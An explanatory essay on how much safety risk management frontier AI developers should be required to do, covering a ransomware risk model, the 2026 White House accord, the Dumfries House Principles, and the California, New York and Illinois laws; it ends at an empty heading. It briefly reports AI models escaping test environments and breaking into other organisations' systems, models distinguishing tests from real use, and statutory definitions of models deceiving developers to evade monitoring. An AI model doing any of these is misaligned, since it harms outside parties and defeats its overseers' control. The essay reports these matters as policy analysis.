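# How much safety risk management should be required of companies that build frontier AI

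## What risk management asks of a company that builds frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. A model that helps a programmer find a flaw in a company's software can also help a thief exploit it, and most of the loss then falls on people who never dealt with the AI developer. Governments, researchers and the developers themselves disagree about how much developers should have to do to find, measure and reduce such risks, and about who should check that work.

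The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what it will then do. Most such efforts were still voluntary when the report came out in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law.

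Risk management means identifying risks, estimating them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing those that are not. It has a long history outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. One example that illustrates all five is criminals using an AI model to attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents a numerical model of this crime, which makes it possible to see what each step requires.

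### Planning

During planning, the company decides what it will look for and how much risk it will accept. It has to write down what it expects people to do with the model and what they could predictably do against its wishes. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is written for people who draft safety standards, calls the latter "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and this plainly includes ransomware. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

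The harder part is setting a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much risk is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, these rules are numerical. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model able to break into a small firm's network without expert help needs stronger protection before release. This kind of threshold is easier to test than a limit on losses, but it is only a proxy for the risk because it leaves out how many criminals there are, how well firms defend themselves and what an attack costs them.

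Data alone cannot produce the criterion. Setting it requires managers with the authority to hold back a product, people who understand the crime, and preferably someone to represent the small firms, whose losses the company is agreeing to accept.

### Identification

Next, the company works out how the harm could happen. This takes staff who know at least as much about criminals as about models. Murray and colleagues describe a group of about ten attackers with roughly $1 million in funding, who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang to attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. AI could make such a group more skilled or faster, draw new groups into ransomware, or let existing groups target better-defended victims. The company has to decide which of these separate paths to harm are plausible enough to study.

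Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less attention to how people access it and what they connect it to. This gap matters a good deal for ransomware, because a model that gives advice in a chat window can carry out part of the attack itself when it has tools for running commands on a network.

Records of past incidents help up to a point. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they favour incidents that drew public attention, and none can include kinds of incident that have not happened yet. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware operation carried out partly by a person at the keyboard and partly by an AI agent. Baciu's employer, the security firm Bitdefender, had not investigated a case of that kind before.

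### Analysis

Risk analysis means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Murray and colleagues split the ransomware risk into four factors: how many groups attack, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs the victim. They started with a scenario where AI gives criminals no real help. The low and high figures below are the 5th and 95th percentiles of their estimates.

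| Factor, before any help from AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups of this type | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds technically | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per success (most victims pay nothing) | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts, about 128 successes and some $104 million in losses a year. This is only rough, because Murray and colleagues sample from the whole ranges and their averages will differ. The inputs are rough estimates too. To get ten groups, they assumed 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and reduced that number using a series of rough fractions. For the attempts per group, they tried three methods, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The number of attempts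 a year ranges from 75, with both inputs at their low values, to 20,000, with both at their high values. Better data would narrow this range, but much of it is not public, because criminals do not publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

All of that comes before AI enters the calculation. A developer's main evidence of how much its model adds to the risk comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Murray and colleagues took two existing sets of hacking tasks and asked security experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For this one crime, a full set is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason. The process has at least two rounds and takes weeks or months. To save labour, the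 researchers also had a language model simulate experts. The human experts' estimates of the added risk were much higher than the language model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

The tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A company may give the model fewer attempts or poorer tools than criminals will later give it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. After release, the developer can study its own usage logs, but estimating harm also requires records of losses from victims, insurers and the police.

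### Risk evaluation

The fourth step, risk evaluation, is deciding whether the estimated risk meets the criterion from the planning stage. The name is confusing because it sounds like a test of the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that free access to a new model would double the chance that an attempt succeeds and change nothing else. Expected losses would rise from about $104 million to about $209 million a year. This increase is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, releasing another one seems to add almost nothing. Every company can reason this way while total risk keeps growing, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues also raise.

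A company that works with capability thresholds never sees these sums. It checks whether its model crosses a threshold, and what follows depends on the company. Meta's framework specifies outcomes such as not releasing the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply progressively stronger safeguards. Developers often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests, though the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

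By this stage the data are fixed. The company needs a senior person who can judge how far to trust an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten, and who can say no when a launch date is close.

### Mitigation

If the risk is too high, the company reduces it and then estimates it again. Under ISO/IEC's order of preference, the company first designs the hazard out, then adds guards, and only then relies on instructions to users. Designing the hazard out comes first because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

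A company could design the hazard out of a model by keeping certain knowledge out of the training data. This is difficult for ransomware, because defenders need largely the same skills to close a hole in a network as attackers need to find it. The company is left with guards, such as training the model to refuse criminal requests, watching for suspicious accounts and limiting who may use the strongest functions. It needs engineers to build these defences, other people to keep attacking them, and staff to monitor what happens after release. The attacks are necessary, as shown by a public competition cited by Ziosi and colleagues, which collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Some useful protections, such as an isolated backup at the victim's firm, are outside the developer's control.

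Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If they prevented half of the extra losses in the example, the model would still add about $52 million in losses a year. The company would have to compare that figure with its criterion and then accept the risk, add more safeguards, or keep the model off the market.

### Risk to the company and harm to other people

So far the sums have counted the losses of small firms. A company can follow all five steps and count something else.

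ISO 31000, the general standard from the international standards body ISO (2018), covers risks that organisations face. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Under the guide, a risk is tolerable if society, by its current values, accepts it in the given context.

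In the ransomware case, a developer that follows ISO 31000 would ask how the attacks could affect its plans, through lawsuits, lost customers or perhaps a new law. It may choose to make public safety one of its objectives, and then much of the difference between managing risks to the company and managing risks to the public disappears. It may also transfer the risk, for example by insuring itself against lawsuits, which lowers its own risk but doesn't help a firm whose files are locked. Ziosi and colleagues therefore exclude such transfers and count only measures that reduce harm.

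Suppose a developer's safeguards cost $10 million a year and prevent $52 million in losses, of which the developer would have had to pay $2 million in court. The public as a whole gains $42 million, but the developer loses $8 million, and a competitor without the safeguards saves the full $10 million. Economists call the losses that a company leaves to others external costs. They are the basic reason for thinking that a well-run company, acting sensibly in its own interest, may still do too little to prevent harm.

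The gap may be narrower than this, because courts, customers and its own staff make the company bear some of the cost. ISO/IEC Guide 51 also lists cost-effectiveness among the factors that can determine tolerable risk, so it does not call for safety at any price. Much of the disagreement is about how far these pressures close the gap.

### Three kinds of rule

A government that wants to close the rest of the gap has to decide what its rules will specify. ISO/IEC gives drafters of safety standards a related choice. They can assess the risks of specific, known hazards themselves, or leave the manufacturer to identify hazards and assess their risks.

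Prescriptive rules name the measures a company must take. For example, a law could require developers to check the identity of anyone who uses a model for security testing, and to keep the records for a year. An inspector can verify this quickly. But whoever writes the rule must know beforehand which measures work, and for frontier AI the evidence on that is thin and soon out of date.

Performance-based rules set a result, such as the share of criminal requests that a model must refuse in a standard test or a limit on the losses it may add. Each company can then find the cheapest way to achieve that result, provided that somebody can measure it. A refusal rate can be measured, though a model that does well on the test can still help a criminal who keeps trying. The public cares about added losses, but the table above shows that nobody is close to measuring them.

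Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and run its own risk management but lets it choose the measures. The developer would have to list foreseeable misuses, estimate the risks, set its criterion in advance, act on the outcome and keep records of each step. This approach makes sense where the company knows more about its product than the regulator does. But a company can produce the documents without reducing the risk, and an inspector needs considerable expertise to tell whether it has. Actual laws often mix the three kinds of regulation.

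There are four main views on how much to require. The least demanding is that voluntary commitments and the law that already applies to every company are enough. A somewhat stricter view is that each company may design its own safeguards but should publish them, so that outsiders can compare its promises with its conduct. A third view is that the law should require the full process, from planning to mitigation. The most demanding view is that government, rather than the companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable and inspect the companies to check that they stay within that limit.

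## The view that voluntary commitments and existing law are enough

The least demanding of the four views is also federal policy in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models that creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

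People who hold this view still expect developers to test their models and guard against misuse. They rely on public promises, lawsuits and the criminal law to make that happen, and they think a new statute would do more harm than good.

### Rules written too early

Legislators can only base a law on what people know when they write it, and knowledge about AI changes within months. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in September, telling reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI.

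California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows how this can happen. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a rough way of picking out the generation after GPT-4.

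Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power and time to work on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations used in training also became harder. For example, developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, and it is not obvious whether the computing used to generate that text should count.

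This is good evidence against a fixed number, but it doesn't show that every early rule would fail. Only the test for which models the law covered went out of date. A duty to write a safety plan and take reasonable care would have made as much sense for o1 as for GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law should instead cover the large companies at the frontier, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research, whatever models they build. The worry about early rules applies more strongly to prescriptive rules, which tie companies to particular safeguards.

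### What companies know about their models

Trump defended self-policing on the grounds that AI models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. He told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The accord starts from a similar idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

This argument has considerable merit. In the ransomware example, the developer has the usage logs, knows which tools the model had during testing, and employs the engineers who built the safeguards. A government inspector would have to learn most of this from the developer.

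But this is a reason for companies to do the work, which management-based regulation can require. Companies also know little about victims' actual losses. The accord asks each company to bring in an outside auditor, so the signers evidently think outsiders can learn enough to be useful.

### The lead over China

Supporters also fear that heavy duties would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. An American law binds American developers, and Chinese competitors could use any delay to catch up. New methods spread quickly. Less than a year after o1's release, Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that other frontier companies, including China's DeepSeek, had replicated the approach behind it. If a less careful developer took the lead as a result of the law, the law could increase risk.

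The strength of this argument depends on how long the duties would delay a model's release. Two extra weeks of testing would hardly change the race, but six months might. Money matters less, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and the $10 million of safeguards in the ransomware example would be a small part of that.

Some developers appear to think a certain amount of delay is worthwhile. Before the White House meeting, several had called for a slower pace at the frontier, most vocally Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After the meeting, Amodei said the companies had to work together so that "we can win" the race "and win safely". These calls do not refute the argument about China, because a slowdown that every developer joins is easier to accept than a duty on American companies alone.

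### Regulating uses instead of models

Some people accept that new rules may be necessary but want them to apply to how people use AI. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the argument, this leaves developers free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. The same model can tutor a student, sort job applications or help write ransomware, so a single rule for the model is likely to be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

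Much of the necessary law already exists. Identity fraud and extortion by ransomware are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. Trump took this approach when asked about misuse. He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, and added, "I believe we are going to nab them."

However, rules on how AI is used can be more burdensome than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the European Union's AI Act and a series of American state bills. Under such rules, every business that uses AI for a regulated purpose may have to pay compliance costs, whereas only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Some businesses will decide not to use AI as a result, and developers will lose customers.

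A more serious problem is that a model can do harm before it has any users. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A law against misuse does little in such cases because nobody has misused the model. Even when a criminal is involved, the police usually start work after the victim's files are locked, while a developer's safeguards can stop the attack beforehand.

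### Leaving carelessness to the courts

When a developer causes harm through carelessness, the victims can sue. In a typical negligence case they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their loss. A court decides what reasonable care required after the accident, when it knows what happened and can see the company's internal documents, so nobody has to define reasonable care in advance for a model that does not exist yet. The court can weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. The standard can also rise, so a test that only the most careful developer ran in 2024 may be the minimum a court expects a few years later.

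The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care, and developers take it seriously. According to Duball, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which one of its systems, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed the case in San Francisco under a Californian law against computer intrusion. They cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. The case therefore tests more than general law, because legislators wrote that act for companies like OpenAI.

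Anthropic used the word "unpredictable" in its warning, and it also told investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. A company cannot sensibly base its safety spending on damages that nobody can estimate, and this weakens the argument that existing law is enough.

Many victims would have trouble bringing a case. A small firm hit by ransomware would have to find out which model the criminals had used and show that the attack would have failed without it. With the most likely values in Murray and colleagues' model, a successful attack costs about $815,000 on average. That is a serious loss for a firm of 100 people, but a small sum for funding a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world. Damages also come too late to prevent the first disaster, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

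Alex Pascal, a critic of the accord who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, also wants "robust legal liability", but alongside regulation. Liability seems better suited to supplementing regulation than to replacing it.

### The White House accord

The accord's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The text reportedly came from Zuckerberg, who had pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping.

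Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as the developer intends, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
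2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

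The accord provides for a good deal of checking but sets no limit on risk. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The accord contains no risk acceptance criterion or capability threshold, and it does not require a company to hold a model back in any situation. A developer could keep all four promises and still release a model that doubled the success rate of ransomware attacks, as long as the developer's controls worked as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

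The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gave the accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg was also modest about the accord, telling reporters "this is a start".

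### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments in the first two columns below.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What this leaves open |
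|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, how much it may examine, and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls themselves must work |
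| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is, and whether it is the same at every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting takes place, and what follows if the committee finds a failure |

A company could meet the December deadlines with some appointments, a signed contract and a press release. The auditors start up to a month before the companies need to have any minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against, though they can use that month to learn how the company works. There is also no deadline for finishing, so the first report under a contract signed on 31 December could come in March or in 2028.

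LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but notes that any repercussions for missing one are unknown. Still, the dates are an improvement on the September text because people can check whether companies meet them. In January, for example, a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

### The Dumfries House Principles

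Another set of voluntary commitments followed on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks to draft ten principles. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Others concern the environment, work and education. The text also includes a call for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

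Some of the detailed provisions are more practical. For example, Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that when AI plays a part in a decision that greatly affects someone's health or education, that person should be able to appeal to a human. But nobody is responsible for checking whether companies comply.

Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values, as quoted in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

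It is unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. According to the foundation's announcement, people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in developing the principles, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of these companies signatories.

The principles are much looser than the accord. A reporter can find out whether Nvidia has hired an auditor, but would struggle to establish whether it has been prudent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The British government also seems to consider the principles insufficient. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch, but he wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

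### Whether promises survive competition

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company can drop them when they become expensive. In the ransomware example, the developer lost $8 million a year by keeping its safeguards, and a promise to keep them does not reduce that loss. A rival without safeguards may also reach customers sooner, and the careful developer's board will start to question the expense. Every company might prefer that all of them keep the promise, but each would still gain by being the only one to break it. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer.

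Pascal blames "race dynamics" of this kind for unsafe decisions by frontier developers, and there is some evidence of the pressure. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This is one case at one company, and developers' records of following their own safety frameworks provide broader evidence. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) describes a race "being run without rules" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

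Supporters can reply that a public promise changes a company's incentives somewhat. A chief executive who breaks a commitment signed next to the president risks embarrassment in front of customers, investors and staff. Thesis9 makes a similar point about the Dumfries House Principles, which campaigners and regulators can cite against any company that ignores them.

A victim's lawyers could also present the accord in court as evidence of what leading developers consider reasonable care, and could try this even against a company that did not sign. This is probably the best version of the view, because the promises then help set the standard that courts enforce. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

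Finally, voluntary commitments can be a step toward legislation. The signers of the accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Waiting a year may let legislators see which audits found real problems and which produced only paperwork. That would address much of the worry about writing rules too early.

That works only if someone eventually writes the law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. Meanwhile, companies can cite the accord as a reason no law is needed. Meeting the deadlines will not show whether the promises can withstand competition, because hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little. A better test would be what a company does when its auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch and a rival is about to release a similar model.

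## The view that companies should design their own safeguards and publish them

Under the White House accord, a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. People who hold this view want to add one, while still letting the company decide what to promise. A developer would have to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws along these lines since September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "signs of an emerging consensus" on the approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

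### Trust but verify

The slogan for this view, "trust but verify," comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them choose their own methods, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods and allows public bodies to check their claims.

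Legislators also face what the Carnegie study calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by giving legislators evidence while they decide what else to require.

This approach answers two of the arguments for voluntary commitments fairly well. A law that names no particular safeguard cannot tie companies to an obsolete one, and the engineers who know the model still design its protections. John Bailey makes the first point in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws. He finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

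The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes a company disclose its finances and leaves investors to judge them. Investors who dislike what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares, but a small firm hit by ransomware never chose to deal with the AI developer, so reading the developer's framework would not have protected it. Disclosure helps such victims only if someone else, such as a regulator, a large customer or a legislature, acts on it.

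### What California's SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten matters:

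- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting and testing capability thresholds for catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards when a model crosses a threshold
- reviewing the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
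- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around human oversight

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The list covers most of the five steps of risk management, but the company supplies nearly all the content. For example, the company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the act does not require it to use any. It also does not have to set a risk acceptance criterion, because capability thresholds are enough.

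"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight
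- evade the control of its developer or user

The ransomware example from earlier falls well outside this definition. A successful attack costs about $815,000, and a year of attacks costs roughly $104 million. If a criminal directs the attack and the model only assists, the attack would not count however much damage it caused. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 without having any plan for ordinary ransomware.

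The definition is stricter in one respect. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse what its model reveals by showing that a rival's model reveals it too. This rules out part of the marginal-risk reasoning that would let total risk grow with each release.

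When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets or details whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

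Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries matter because a model can do damage before release, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed.

No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A mistaken statement is allowed if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

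**Incidents.** A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
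- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

This provision leaves out a good deal. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under it to report the theft until somebody was hurt. OpenAI may also have had no duty to report its system's break-in at Hugging Face, unless the system had deceived OpenAI in the dangerous way the act describes.

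**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not stop a "covered employee" from warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or punish one who does. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If a worker sues and shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

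These protections are strong, but they cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer in another department who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Moses thinks the protection is relatively good and considers other gaps in the law more urgent (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

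Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, whether the company failed to publish a document, failed to report an incident, misled the public or broke its own framework. In the ransomware example, a developer saved $8 million a year by dropping its safeguards. If a risk that SB 53 does cover had similar costs, one maximum penalty would be less than the savings. Penalties for several violations might outweigh the savings, and so might the publicity from a lawsuit.

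### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version that passed the legislature required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The bill also once required audits, but legislators removed that requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

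Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of the act with California's model. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the consistency between the two states' laws as an alternative to a patchwork of rules.

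The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and still goes further than California's in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make and enforce rules, whereas California would probably need a new statute to make comparable changes to developers' duties.

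Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers among the law's distinctive features, though California already requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates. The law's requirement of an annual audit by an independent third party is a bigger step, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first such mandate in the country.

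| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| State duties that a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports, with copies to the state | Incident reports, framework and audit |

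The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework. This is useful because the public otherwise mostly has to take the company's word for it. The six signers of the White House accord have promised something close to this, but Illinois makes the audit a legal duty. An auditor could still truthfully report that a company had kept every promise in a very weak framework.

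Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* raises the practical problem in its title. Accounting firms know how to gather evidence and stay independent of a client, but few of their staff could tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was any good. The people who could tell are likely to have worked for a developer or to want a job at one.

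### Giving way to federal standards

All three states have planned for possible federal rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks California law if it doesn't follow that standard.

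New York has a similar arrangement for incident reports, but developers must send the state the same reports at the same time, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Illinois goes furthest because, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a federal standard can also replace the state's framework and audit requirements.

In each case the state decides whether the federal standard is good enough. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think this makes a court less likely to find that a future federal law had displaced the state laws by implication. Congress could still displace them expressly.

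### Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based rules

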